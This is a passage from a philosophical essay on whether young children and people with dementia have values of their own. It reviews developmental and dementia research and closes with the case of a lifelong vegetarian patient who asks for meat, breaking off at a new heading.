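Seidman argued in 2009 that valuing something is the same as caring about it. If he is also right, the girl values her brother's health, though in a weaker sense of "value" than Jaworska used in 1999. Even if he is wrong, she still cares about his health, and that care is her own.

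A similar objection applies to people with dementia. Many philosophers think that love responds to reasons, such as a shared history or what is lovable about a person. A woman who has forgotten her wedding and can't say what her husband is like seems to have lost her reasons for loving him. In *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart* (2017), Andrew Franklin-Hall and Jaworska defend the idea that people can go on loving as their other abilities fail. One possible explanation is that people can respond to reasons they can't put into words. If the woman brightens at her husband's dry way of telling a story and at nobody else's, she is still responding to something lovable about him.

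### Cares that a disease produces

Brain disease can also create interests. A retired teacher with frontotemporal dementia who never cared about bottle tops might start to collect them, sort them every day and panic when his wife throws some away. It seems wrong to call this interest his own when brain damage explains it.

Some of these new interests are not cares on Jaworska's account. If the teacher sorts bottle tops for hours but takes no pleasure in a rare one and doesn't mind if they rust, he probably has a compulsion. If he misses them mainly because sorting calms him, he may be attached to them much as Blake is to his blanket.

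But other new interests will meet the definition. Suppose a widow in a care home becomes devoted to another resident. She worries when he doesn't come to lunch, saves him the crossword and is angry with a nurse who speaks to him sharply. Her disease may have contributed by removing her lifelong reserve. Jaworska's definition contains no condition about where caring comes from, and adding one that ruled out physical causes would exclude most caring. Sleeplessness and hormones, for example, play some part in how new parents come to love a baby, and nobody concludes that the love isn't theirs.

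The widow's devotion passes Bratman's test, even though it connects her with nothing in the previous eighty years. The test concerns whether an attitude ties a person's life together from when it begins, and hers connects Monday's worry to Tuesday's relief. If the test also required a connection to the past, anybody's new love would fail it. Her cares would fail if they changed every few hours, because no pattern would last long enough to unify her life.

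Even if we accept that the devotion is her own, we still have to decide how much weight to give it against what she cared about before her illness. Her children may think, perhaps rightly, that she would once have been horrified by it. The conflict is then between what she cared about earlier and what she cares about now, and both are her own.

### Newborns and people with very severe dementia

A newborn cries when she is hungry and settles when somebody holds her. She has feelings, but they don't track how anyone or anything is faring. A man in the last stage of Alzheimer's disease may relax when he hears a familiar song, flinch from cold hands, and otherwise respond to no one. On Jaworska's account, as far as we can tell, neither cares about anything, so neither has values of their own.

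This does not mean that either of them lacks moral standing. Jaworska argued that the capacity to care is *sufficient* for full standing, not that it is necessary, so a newborn may have full standing on some other ground. She later helped develop one such ground, which is that a baby can take part in a relationship in which somebody raises her as a person.

It is less clear where the line falls. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that the properties philosophers appeal to usually come in degrees, so a theory has to justify both the property and how much of it is enough. Caring comes in degrees too. A one-year-old may be upset when her father is upset but show no relief when he recovers, and at eighteen months she may show both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that non-utilitarian philosophers generally treat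 moral status as all or nothing, so everyone above the threshold has the same status. On such a view, a very small difference in how much two toddlers care could mean that we owe one far more than the other.

A blurred line is less of a problem for the question of whose wishes are their own. We don't need to name the week when the one-year-old's distress became concern for her father. We can call it hardly hers in the narrower sense at twelve months, partly hers for a long stretch after that, and plainly hers at three years. The end of a life with dementia is similar, but errors there are harder to correct. If we wrongly decide that a one-year-old doesn't care yet, she will soon prove us wrong. A man who can no longer speak or reach out his hand might still be glad that his wife sounds cheerful, but have no way to show it.

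## What studies show about caring in young children and people with dementia

If Jaworska is right that caring needs no reflection, then whether a particular toddler or patient cares about anything is partly a question for psychologists. They can look for the pattern of emotions and desires that Jaworska describes, but they can't tell us whether the caring is the person's own, because that depends on philosophical argument. They have looked for this pattern much more in young children than in people with dementia.

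### Three tests for caring

Many passing reactions look like caring. A toddler may cry because another child's crying frightens her, and a man with dementia may smile at his wife only because she smiled first. Three tests help to tell caring from such reactions.

To count as caring, a concern should persist, as when a girl asks about her brother's fever at breakfast rather than being upset only while he is crying. If someone has a very poor memory, like a woman who forgets her sister's fall within an hour, being alarmed each time she hears the news is enough.

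Someone who cares about another person should also feel distress when things go badly for that person and relief when they improve. A child who has only caught another child's mood should cheer up once her mother takes her out of the room, even if the other child is still upset.

The evidence is also stronger when the person gains nothing by showing concern. If a boy gets a cuddle whenever he comforts his mother, we can't tell whether he wants her to feel better or wants the cuddle. Gaining something doesn't rule out caring, though, since caring about people is often pleasant. A grandmother doesn't care about her grandson any less because she loves hearing him laugh.

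Hardly any study passes all three tests. To rule out personal gain, researchers usually introduce the child to a stranger in a laboratory, but nobody expects her to remain concerned about the stranger the next day. Studies at home can follow children's concern for their families over months, but a small child nearly always has something to gain from keeping her mother happy.

### Concern for others in the second year

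In the best-known home study, *Development of Concern for Others* (1992), Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues trained the mothers of fewer than thirty children to record what their child did when somebody nearby was upset, whether or not the child was to blame. The mothers also sometimes pretended to be hurt or sad. Between the ages of about thirteen months and two years, the children comforted, helped and shared more often and in more ways. For example, a one-year-old might only pat his mother's arm, while a two-year-old might bring her a plaster and ask if it still hurts.

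This study gives good evidence of persistence, because the same children showed concern repeatedly over most of a year. It also gives some evidence of tracking. According to *Caring Babies* (Davidov et al., 2020), researchers count a young child's attempts to explore or ask about someone's distress as signs that the child is trying to understand it. A boy who looks from his mother's face to her finger and says "ow?" is trying to find out how she is, which he would have no reason to do if her crying merely bothered him. The evidence on gain is weaker, since mothers tend to reward kindness. They may also notice it more readily than a stranger would.

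Researchers have found weaker signs of concern in babies. *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011) describes how 37 infants reacted when their mothers pretended to be in distress and when they watched a video of an upset child. Before their first birthday, the infants showed modest signs of sharing the distress and trying to understand it, but they rarely tried to help or comfort anyone until their second year. Davidov and colleagues argue that concern for others begins in infancy and develops gradually.

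Toddlers also don't reliably comfort others. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Prosocial Behavior* cites a study in which children aged 16 to 33 months responded to another child's distress with concern or attempts to help only about 20% of the time. It adds that infants may get upset because they don't clearly distinguish another person's distress from their own, and that young children who see someone upset sometimes go to a parent for comfort themselves.

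Jaworska claims only that small children care about some people, so the low rate of comforting at nursery is not much of a problem for her. Adults mostly ignore a stranger crying on a train too. It would be more serious if toddlers were upset only for themselves, because their distress would then fail the tracking test, however sincere it looked.

Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) tested whether toddlers could sympathize with somebody who showed no emotion. Children of 18 and 25 months watched one adult harm another, for example by destroying something that belonged to her, while the victim kept a neutral face. Other children watched the adult do something similar that did not harm her. The children who saw the harm looked more concerned and later behaved more kindly towards the victim. Since she showed no distress for them to catch, they seem to have worked out that something bad had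 happened to her.

### Helping a stranger at eighteen months

*Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) tested whether 24 eighteen-month-olds would help a man they had just met. In one task, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet with his hands full of magazines. In a third, he dropped a spoon through a hole in a box and didn't know that the box had a flap on the side.

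Toddlers like picking things up and opening doors, so the researchers gave every task a control version in which the adult had no problem. He threw the marker down on purpose, for instance, or bumped into the cabinet while trying to put the magazines on top of it. For each task, twelve children saw the version with the problem and the other twelve saw the control.

In six of the ten tasks, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the adult had a problem than when he didn't, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They usually helped within about five seconds, and in 84% of cases they did so before he had looked at them or said anything. He never thanked or rewarded them.

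The experiment is strong evidence that the children were not helping for personal gain. *The roots of human altruism* (2009) also reports that external rewards undermine helping at this age. In one experiment, 20-month-olds who had received a material reward for helping were less likely to help again than children who had received none. If the children had helped only to get rewards, the rewarded group should have been more likely to help again.

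The experiment provides weaker evidence of tracking. The children responded to what the man was trying to do, but losing a marker does little harm. A helpful shop assistant will hand us the bag we are reaching for without caring much about how our lives go. The experiment also can't test persistence, since each problem was over within half a minute. It shows that toddlers can see what another person wants and are willing to help him get it without a reward, but caring about someone requires more than these abilities.

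Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees. The chimpanzees also helped without a reward, but only when the person was reaching for something. Three animals are too few to show much about chimpanzees in general, though the result fits the suspicion that caring is not uniquely human.

### Do toddlers want to help, or want the person helped?

A child who helps without a reward may still want to be the helper, because she enjoys feeling useful or hopes the adult will like her. If she mainly wants the adult to get his marker, it shouldn't matter to her who hands it to him. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello used this difference to tell the two motives apart in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (2012).

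Researchers studied two-year-olds' motives for helping by measuring their pupils, because a child who helps behaves the same way whatever her motive. Pupils widen when a person is emotionally aroused, and a two-year-old can't control them to make a good impression.

The researchers tested 36 two-year-olds in three groups of twelve. Each child saw a man stacking cans or drawing a picture. He dropped the last can or his crayon and reached for it with mild distress. In one group, the parents let the children help him. In another, the parents held the children back and nobody helped. In the third, the parents held the children back while another adult picked the object up. The researchers measured the children's pupils before and after this, while the children looked at a neutral pattern of bubbles.

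When nobody helped the man, the children's pupils were on average 11% wider afterwards than before. When the child or another adult helped him, they were only 4% wider, and who helped made no measurable difference. Parents also held the children who watched another adult help, so frustration at being held can't explain why the pupils stayed wide when nobody helped.

This is the best evidence that toddlers' concern does not depend on gain, because a child who watches someone else help gets no credit. It is also better evidence of tracking than the earlier experiment, because the children calmed down when the man got what he needed rather than when they themselves had acted. But pupils widen with pleasant excitement as well as with worry, so the measurements alone don't show that the children felt sorry for him.

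Hepach and colleagues argued that toddlers don't help just because they like to see things finished. They pointed to a finding by Vaish and her co-authors that toddlers help more when they feel sympathy for the person. A child who only wanted to see things finished would help everyone equally. The children also calmed down once the man got the object back, even though he never finished his tower or his picture.

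*Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 64 children. Their arousal rose when one adult responded to another's need in the wrong way, but not in a comparable situation where nobody needed help. In a further experiment, children with wider pupils, a sign of arousal, were also quicker to help. An interest in seeing things finished properly does not explain these results well.

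Toddlers sometimes care who does the helping. If an adult who previously helped them needs help, toddlers' arousal stays higher unless they can help him themselves. They seem to want to return the favour in person, as adults do. The man in the original study had done nothing for the toddlers, so this finding doesn't undermine that result, but it means that toddlers have more than one motive for helping.

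Each group had only twelve children, and the same research team produced many of the studies on this topic. The 2016 experiment strengthens the case, but supporting results from an independent team could strengthen it more.

### When many laboratories repeated a famous result

Research on even younger children gives a good reason for caution. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden character with eyes struggling to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the helper and the hinderer, most babies reached for the helper. Many people took this to show that babies evaluate others morally in their first year.

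*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024) reports an attempt by dozens of laboratories to repeat the experiment with infants between about five and ten months old. About half chose the helper, as we would expect if they had chosen at random. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than the earlier work suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

This result doesn't refute the studies of toddlers. Reaching for a kind puppet is different from trying to make someone feel better, and children change a great deal in a year at that age. But the original finding also came from a few small groups of children in one laboratory, and it looked convincing for a long time. Such experiments don't justify claiming that babies under a year care about anyone. The remaining evidence is the modest signs of concern in the 37 infants, which are too few and too brief to show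 a lasting pattern.

### When children begin to talk about and judge their wants

The studies of toddlers count against Frankfurt only if the children show concern before they begin to reflect on their desires. A two-year-old who already reflected on her desires would not be an example of caring without reflection.

Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman studied records of ten English-speaking children's everyday speech and found that the children talked about desires by around age two, but did not clearly talk about beliefs until around three. But a two-year-old who says "want juice" is expressing her desire without assessing it.

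By about three, children react to how well they do on a task. In 1992, Michael Lewis and colleagues reported that three-year-olds showed more pride after succeeding at a hard task than an easy one, and more shame after failing an easy task than a hard one. On Helm's account, pride and shame are part of what turns caring into valuing. But these children were proud of solving puzzles, which doesn't show that they could be ashamed of not having cared about a brother.

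Judging a want is harder. In a study published in 1983, Harriet and Walter Mischel asked children how best to wait for a treat. Four-year-olds tended to choose to keep the treat in view, which makes waiting more difficult. By the end of their fifth year, children were beginning to understand that covering the treat helps. To see why, a child has to treat her craving as something that might get in her way. This is a plausible beginning of Frankfurt's second-order volition, but it falls short of it, since she may only be thinking about how to get the treat.

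Children comfort people and want them helped at eighteen months to two years, but most show little sign of managing their own desires until about four or five. Concern therefore appears about two or three years before reflection. A defender of Frankfurt could say that children take a stand on their desires long before they can talk about it, but he would need evidence other than the caring itself. Otherwise he would be assuming that caring requires reflection.

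### Feelings that outlast the memory of their cause

People with dementia once cared about many things, so researchers face the different problem of finding out which of those cares remain. Many people assume that someone who forgets an event within minutes can't be affected by it for long.

Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, tested this assumption with 17 patients who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of similar age and education. The participants watched sad film clips on one occasion and happy ones on another. Each time, they rated their feelings before the clips and three times afterwards, and took a memory test shortly after the clips ended.

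The patients remembered very little of the films, but their feelings lasted well after their memories had faded. Sadness stayed above its starting level for more than thirty minutes, even in patients who could recall nothing about the sad film.

Earlier research on people with amnesia had found a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* describes a patient who was content not to know why she was happy but kept searching her mind for a reason when she was sad. *Hooked on a Feeling* (Reschke-Hernandez, Belfi and colleagues, 2020) again looked for lasting feelings in people with Alzheimer's disease, using familiar music instead of films. It was not an independent test, because some of the same researchers took part.

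These studies are often good news for families, because a pleasant visit may do a patient good long after she has forgotten it. But they are weaker evidence of caring than they look, because the sadness that persisted was only a mood, no longer about anything. A woman who has forgotten that she watched a film about a dying child is no longer sad for the child, and telling her that the child recovered would not help.

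The film study shows that patients can still respond emotionally to what happens to other people in a story. Caring about someone is partly a disposition to respond in this way, so patients keep at least part of what caring involves. The study also counts against the idea that a poor memory makes emotions shallow. But *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, from the Danish dementia research centre (Videnscenter for Demens), reports that ten of the 17 patients had very mild dementia and the other seven had mild dementia. We can't assume the results hold for people like Margo, whose dementia is probably more advanced.

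A Japanese report comes closer to the cases that interest philosophers, because it concerns the deaths of people the patients presumably loved. Okada and Matsuo (2012), in *Emotional Memory in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease*, describe two patients who each lost a close relative while doctors were following their illness. Both remembered the death over a long period, much longer than half an hour, even though the disease kept progressing. However, there were only two patients, and a person can remember that a relative has died without grieving.

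The evidence from late dementia is even more ambiguous. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias*, a review, reports that patients often keep looking into their spouses' eyes, and that emotion remains an important part of how they communicate even in the late stages. It also reports that people with Alzheimer's disease have a heightened tendency to take on the emotions of those around them, which makes the tracking test especially important. If a man becomes tearful whenever his daughter cries, he may be worried about her or he may only have caught her mood. It would help to see whether he settles when he hears that her problem is over, or just as easily when she leaves the room.

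### Can people with dementia say consistently what matters to them?

People with mild or moderate dementia can often say what they want, which toddlers mostly can't. We then have to ask whether they would give the same answer a week later.

In a study published in 2001, Lynn Feinberg and Carol Whitlatch interviewed 51 people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, along with the relatives who looked after them. They asked each person about preferences and choices in daily life, then repeated the questions roughly a week later. The answers were largely consistent. Participants could also give accurate facts about themselves, which suggests that they understood the questions.

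Consistent answers from people with dementia are in one respect better evidence of a lasting wish than consistent answers from healthy people. A healthy woman may repeat her first answer because she remembers it and doesn't want to seem fickle. A woman who has forgotten the first interview can't do this, so if she says again that she wants to live near her son, the wish has probably lasted. She may instead give the same polite answer to any question about her son, but politeness would not explain consistent answers about everyday choices that have no obviously polite answer.

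A consistent preference alone doesn't show that someone cares about something. A man may prefer showers to baths for forty years without caring about showers in Jaworska's sense. To learn what he does care about, researchers would have to ask about the people and projects in his life and why they matter to him.

*Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* describes a questionnaire of this kind. The researchers gave it to 153 healthy older adults and 38 people with early-stage dementia, who left hardly any questions blank. One part measured how much they worried about being a burden to their families, on a scale from 3 to 15. The people with dementia scored 11.49 on average and the healthy group 11.13. This worry can come from pride, but it is usually at least partly concern for their families.

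Michele Karel and colleagues studied whether patients could connect their medical choices with their values. They compared small groups of older people who had dementia, schizophrenia or neither. People with mild to moderate dementia could often discuss treatments in terms of what mattered to them, but they found it harder than people with neither condition to explain their choices in terms of relationships they valued.

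This finding is awkward for Jaworska's first reply, which relied heavily on what Martha said about helping others. Patients may have trouble explaining how a treatment would affect people they love because they no longer value them as they did, but it is more likely that the task is hard in other ways. A patient has to imagine an operation, think what it would mean for her husband and put the connection into words. She could fail at this and still be very worried when he is late home.

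Dementia also makes such tasks harder as it advances. In one study, researchers asked 47 patients, most with mild impairment, to rate descriptions of various states of health. Thirty-six completed the exercise, and their answers were generally consistent over time. The completion rate was 44% for those with moderate impairment and 82% for the others. Questionnaires therefore become less usable at the moderate stage, and people at that stage are the ones Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about.

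### What people want over weeks and months

A week is not very long, since caring about something should last for months. Ideally, researchers would follow the same patients through the moderate stage of dementia and record what they continued to want.

In *Testing a Preference Tool in Different Care Settings in Germany* (2021), Bergmann, Stacke and colleagues asked 48 older people in need of care how important various everyday matters were to them, and asked 41 of them again two weeks later. What people rated as important depended partly on where they lived. For example, those who received care at home gave more weight to social contact and food, while nursing-home residents cared more about washing and how staff treated them. But the study was not limited to people with dementia, and its two-week interval was barely longer than the one in the American study.

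*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* covers a much longer period. The researchers asked 82 frail older people how important six aims were to them, and reached 64 of them again after 24 weeks. Among those who could be compared, wishes to be comfortable and to stay independent were stable in 86%, the wish to support people close to them in 82%, and the wish to extend life in only 61%.

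These participants had been acutely ill and the study was not about dementia, so they are useful mainly as a comparison. Their wish to support others mostly persisted, and it concerns other people's good. If nearly one frail person in five changes how much weight she gives to supporting those she loves, the same change in a patient with dementia does not by itself show that she no longer has values.

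Few good studies have followed what people with moderate dementia care about over a period of months. This gap matters because, although a carer can often see that a patient has wanted the same thing all winter, she is as prone to wishful thinking as any relative.

### When the disease damages caring itself

Most of the patients studied so far have had Alzheimer's disease. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia can take nearly the opposite course, damaging sympathy for others while memory is still fairly good.

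*Frontal and temporal lobe contributions to emotional enhancement of memory* reports a small comparison in which people with Alzheimer's disease remembered stories less well than people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, and both groups remembered less than healthy people. If memory mattered most for caring about people, we would expect Alzheimer's disease to damage that caring more than frontotemporal dementia does.

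In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked relatives which changes made a patient seem like a different person. They recruited 248 people through online support groups, most of them married to or living with the patient. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that mainly destroys control of the muscles.

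| What relatives rated | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| I still know who the patient is (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep the changes go (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Effect on daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

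Relatives compared how much people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease and ALS had changed. They found people with frontotemporal dementia the most changed and people with ALS the least, although the three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree. The difference between the two dementias was moderate, and many relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease also felt that the patient had changed a great deal.

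The researchers then analyzed all the symptoms together to see which ones went with a change in perceived identity. Changes in moral traits had by far the strongest connection. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people vary) in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure for language problems was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

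The connection could also run in the other direction, since a wife may rate her husband as less kind because she feels that she has lost him. Relatives who join support groups may also have had an unusually hard time. The study measured how patients seemed to others, which doesn't show who they are or whether they still care about anyone. The moral traits it measured also include more than concern for other people.

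In the study, the people who knew the patients best were much more disturbed when a patient stopped being decent than when a patient lost memories. They mostly didn't think that memory loss had taken away what made the patient herself, which casts doubt on a popular view of Alzheimer's disease.

Frontotemporal dementia also offers some evidence that caring is different from wanting. Strohminger and Nichols asked patients' relatives about symptoms the disease can cause, including reduced warmth and blunted emotions, but also increased sex drive, changes in eating and repetitive compulsive behaviour. A man with the disease may crave sweets all day and be unmoved when his wife breaks her wrist. He has strong desires, but he seems to have lost the emotions that made her important to him.

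Such a man may still know that a husband ought to mind. In 2005, Mario Mendez and colleagues reported that patients with frontotemporal dementia still knew ordinary moral rules but did worse when a moral judgment depended on an immediate emotional reaction. These patients resemble the woman who wants to care about her brother and feels nothing. A person can know what is worth caring about without caring about it, which supports Jaworska's view that emotions are a large part of caring.

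We shouldn't overstate the contrast between frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease, since apathy and blunted emotions also occur in Alzheimer's. Apathy can also hide caring, because a patient who can't get himself to act may still be upset when his wife hurts her wrist. People with frontotemporal dementia also differ from one another. We therefore can't tell from either diagnosis alone whether a particular man still loves his wife.

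### Which philosophical claims the evidence supports

The evidence shows little more than early signs of concern in infants under a year old. Between about twelve and eighteen months, children begin to comfort and help people, but we can't yet tell how often they do this because they care about the person rather than because they are briefly upset or curious.

There is good evidence that children care about others by about age two. Toddlers are concerned about a person who shows no distress, want a stranger to get help even when they get no credit, and respond with concern to their families over a period of months. No single experiment combines these findings, so it remains possible that the children who calm down when a stranger gets his crayon have no lasting concern for anyone. But that seems far-fetched, since their mothers see such concern at home. Jaworska's claim that children can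 care before they reflect is therefore well supported, and Frankfurt's claim that very young children have no stake in what moves them looks much less plausible.

From about age three, children also show the pride and shame that Helm connects with valuing, and by four or five some begin to manage their own desires. But the studies don't show that a three-year-old values her brother's health in the demanding sense Jaworska used in 1999.

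People with mild Alzheimer's disease can usually state their values, repeat them a week later and give reasons for some of them. This suggests that people can still have values after a diagnosis of dementia. But many of these people can still reflect, so this doesn't show that someone can have values without reflecting.

The philosophical disagreement matters most at the moderate stage of dementia, for which there is the least evidence. Some patients at this stage still express consistent preferences, and individual cases such as Martha's suggest that some still value things. This counts against Dworkin's general claim that people with serious dementia form no view of what matters, if he meant it to cover this stage, but it doesn't show how many of them care about something, or for how long. Researchers could find out more by giving patients ordinary news about people they love, over several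 months, and recording whether good news consistently pleases them and bad news consistently worries them. Patients wouldn't need to explain their values or remember earlier conversations.

We have evidence that people with severe dementia have feelings, but very little evidence that they care about things. A man who relaxes when he hears his wife's voice may be glad she is there, or he may just find the sound soothing, and researchers have not yet found a reliable way to tell which.

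## When present cares conflict with an earlier or a later self

Ruth is a hypothetical eighty-two-year-old with moderate dementia. She gave up meat at twenty-five because she thought it was wrong to kill animals for food, and she kept to this for over fifty years. One evening at her care home, she sees the sausages on her neighbour's plate and asks for some. Ruth still worries about her daughter and is proud of the roses outside her window, so we can grant that she has values of her own. That doesn't settle whether her carers should give her the sausages, because she also had values of her own when she refused meat.

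The Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* reports that some lifelong vegetarians and vegans with dementia ask their carers for meat. According to Vegetarian for Life's *Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia* (2024), a Swedish ethics committee decided that serving meat was the best solution for Oscar, a dedicated vegan with Alzheimer's disease.

A small child's present cares can conflict with those of the adult she will become. Nobody can yet ask that adult what she wants, and her wants will depend partly on how people treat the child now.

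### When losing a value counts as changing one's mind

We don't usually hold people to what they used to want. The philosopher Derek Parfit strongly wanted to be a poet when he was young, but he thought it absurd to suppose that this gave him any reason to write poems once he no longer wanted to. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Andrew Franklin-Hall asks why present values normally replace former ones, and whether the reason still holds when someone has dementia.

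His answer depends on the idea, which Jaworska also held in 1999, that valuing something involves a judgment that could be mistaken. A person's latest judgment replaces her earlier ones, much as a new belief about when the train leaves replaces the old one. If we gave weight to every view she had ever held about how to live, we would not be treating any of them as her view. So even an observer who thinks her old values were wiser has to accept that she has made up her mind.

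But this applies only if she has actually made up her mind. Franklin-Hall calls people *answerable* for a change in their values if they can still understand and appreciate the reasons for the old value, so that it makes sense to ask why they gave it up. They don't have to have given it up deliberately. His example is Don, who always meant to stay a bachelor, found himself with a child and a wife, and is now delighted with family life. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can still see what was attractive about having no family responsibilities. People don't even need to remember their old values. A woman who lost all memory of her past in an accident, but could otherwise think normally, could still consider her former reasons if somebody told her about them.

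Someone who can no longer grasp those reasons is in a different position. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who wrote that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Her old value is then her last real judgment on the matter. Franklin-Hall says it gives her an *enduring interest*, which can still affect what is good for her.

Franklin-Hall calls this the *Revision Model*. It applies to each value separately, so the same patient may have knowingly dropped one value, which no longer counts, and lost her understanding of another, which still counts. Her present cares also count, including those too simple to involve any judgment. He imagines a scholar with dementia who can no longer care about his research but now appreciates his family's company more than he ever did. His relatives might serve his interests both by getting his book finished and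 by visiting often.

Many former values lapse anyway. Someone who loved city life for the way it made her feel has no enduring interest in it once the noise only upsets her. Franklin-Hall also discounts values that rest on false predictions, such as the expectation that life with dementia would be miserable. The values he thinks most likely to endure concern nearly finished projects, ties to particular people, the traditions of a family or community, how a person wants others to treat her, and her personal ideals. One of his examples is Mr. Amato, who walks around his care home half-dressed and doesn't mind, although privacy and propriety used to be essential to his idea of a dignified life.

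The model is about what is good for a person. It leaves out her right to run her own life and the interests of others, so it doesn't settle whether Margo's doctors should follow her directive.

### Why not listen to only one of the two selves?

Franklin-Hall argues against two models. On the *Presentist Model*, which he attributes to Dresser, nothing a person used to value can affect her interests unless she can still care about it. On the *Status Model*, which he attributes to both Dworkin and Jaworska, her present outlook has sole authority as long as she can still value or care about things, and her former values have that authority once she can't.

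Franklin-Hall argues against the Status Model with the case of Ms. Henderson, who had long given part of her income to her church and meant to do so for the rest of her life. Dementia has destroyed her understanding of this commitment. The Status Model implies that the gifts still matter to her good only if she cares about nothing else. If her cat is the one thing she still cares about, the gifts don't matter now but would if she stopped being fond of it. Yet her fondness for the cat seems irrelevant to whether the gifts matter.

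He also describes Ms. Bell, who once thought it very important to keep her family's heirlooms in the family and now happily gives them away to neighbours and friends. Suppose she still cares about making people happy at eighty-five but cares about nothing at eighty-eight. On Jaworska's version of the Status Model, her old wish about the heirlooms stops mattering and then starts mattering again. A daughter who foresaw this would have to hide the heirlooms while her mother still enjoyed giving them away, to protect an interest her mother will have only when she is much more ill.

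Jaworska could reply that carers use the patient's old values only as a substitute, because they need some guidance once the patient can't give any. But this would explain only why carers consult those values, not why following them is *good for* Ms. Bell.

The case against the Presentist Model is weaker. Franklin-Hall begins with the common view that a man is badly off if his friends betray him behind his back, even if he never finds out. If so, what is good for people can't depend only on what they feel. Hawkins can accept this, because she thinks something benefits people if they would welcome it at the time were they aware of it. Franklin-Hall replies with the case of Jay, who left his family and desperately wants his daughter to forgive him. She does, and says so on his voicemail, but he is so ill that the message only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Hawkins has to say that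 the daughter's forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks it did, because what matters is how Jay sees things when he is himself. From there, he says, it is only "a short step" to accepting that values still count when a patient has lost them without ever revising them.

That step needs more support than he suggests. Jay still wants forgiveness despite his illness, and would be moved by the message if he felt better. Ruth may show no objection to meat even on her best days. A presentist could therefore make allowances for fever and exhaustion and still deny that a value Ruth has completely lost can make anything good for her now. Franklin-Hall appeals to how families talk. If a devoted grandmother no longer recognizes her grandchildren, her family will say that she isn't herself, not that she has changed her mind about them. Families do talk this way, but that doesn't show that their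 visits still benefit her. He has explained why former values might matter in dementia when they ordinarily don't, but anyone who thinks they never matter can still reject the explanation.

### What to put on Ruth's plate

| View | Does Ruth's old objection to meat affect her good now? |
|---|---|
| Presentist Model | No, if she can no longer care about it |
| Jaworska's Status Model | No, because she still cares about her daughter and her roses |
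| Dworkin's Status Model | Yes, because she has lost her sense of her life as a whole |
| Revision Model | Yes, if she can no longer understand it, but her present wishes count too |

To apply the Revision Model, Ruth's carers first have to find out what she has lost. The Alzheimer's Society page suggests that people who ask for meat have forgotten that they don't eat it. Suppose a carer tells Ruth that the sausages are pork and that she has always been a vegetarian, and Ruth pushes the plate away. She had forgotten a fact, but her values haven't changed. If she says instead that she used to be very strict and can't see why it mattered so much, she seems to be answerable for the change and should be given the sausages. Her old conviction becomes an enduring interest only if she can't understand the explanation even on good days. Franklin-Hall insists that in all but the most severe cases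 somebody has to talk to the patient about her past outlook, because the diagnosis alone doesn't show that she can no longer understand it.

The carers also need to know what kind of conviction it was. Franklin-Hall thinks that ordinary moral standards stop applying to people who are no longer accountable for what they do. If Ruth only believed that she had a duty not to support killing animals, she does nothing wrong by eating a sausage now, just as a confused patient who takes someone's biscuit isn't a thief. But she may also have wanted never to be someone who eats animals, whatever happened to her, and that ideal can still apply. Vegetarian for Life describes how a care provider served ham to Douglas Grant, who no longer remembered having been a vegetarian for over fifty years. His daughter Karen said she was upset about the "lack of respect for his identity" and not about the meat itself.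 Her remark fits the second kind of conviction, though many families would struggle to say which kind a parent had.

Even if the conviction endures, Ruth's carers have to weigh it against what she wants today. Her request may be a passing desire that she will forget by the end of the meal. In *Loss of capacity and requests for meat*, the charity Vegetarian for Life advises carers to consider serving vegetarian food that looks like what the others are eating. If Ruth enjoys a soya sausage just as much, her carers can respect both her old conviction and her present wish.

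In the hard case, only pork will satisfy Ruth, and she is upset every evening when she doesn't get it. Franklin-Hall suggests that we imagine Ruth just before her illness, watching her present self with sympathy and knowing that she will soon be in that position. Then we ask what she would want. She might say that she would rather eat pork than cry at every meal. He admits that this approach may seem to favour the earlier self, but says that only someone without the impairment can consider both points of view.

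How much the patient stands to lose now also matters. The philosopher Ben Davies, in *Diet, Changing Desires, and Dementia*, argues that it would be indefensible to refuse pain relief to a frightened, confused patient because of past commitments that mean nothing to her now. He says the same about life-prolonging care for a patient whose life is still good, yet he admits that the vegetarian campaign has made him hesitate. These views may be consistent, because the losses differ so much in size. Ruth loses very little if she misses a sausage, so even a modest enduring interest could outweigh that loss, whereas the frightened patient would suffer hours of pain because of her old commitments.

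### Which wishes would she disown?

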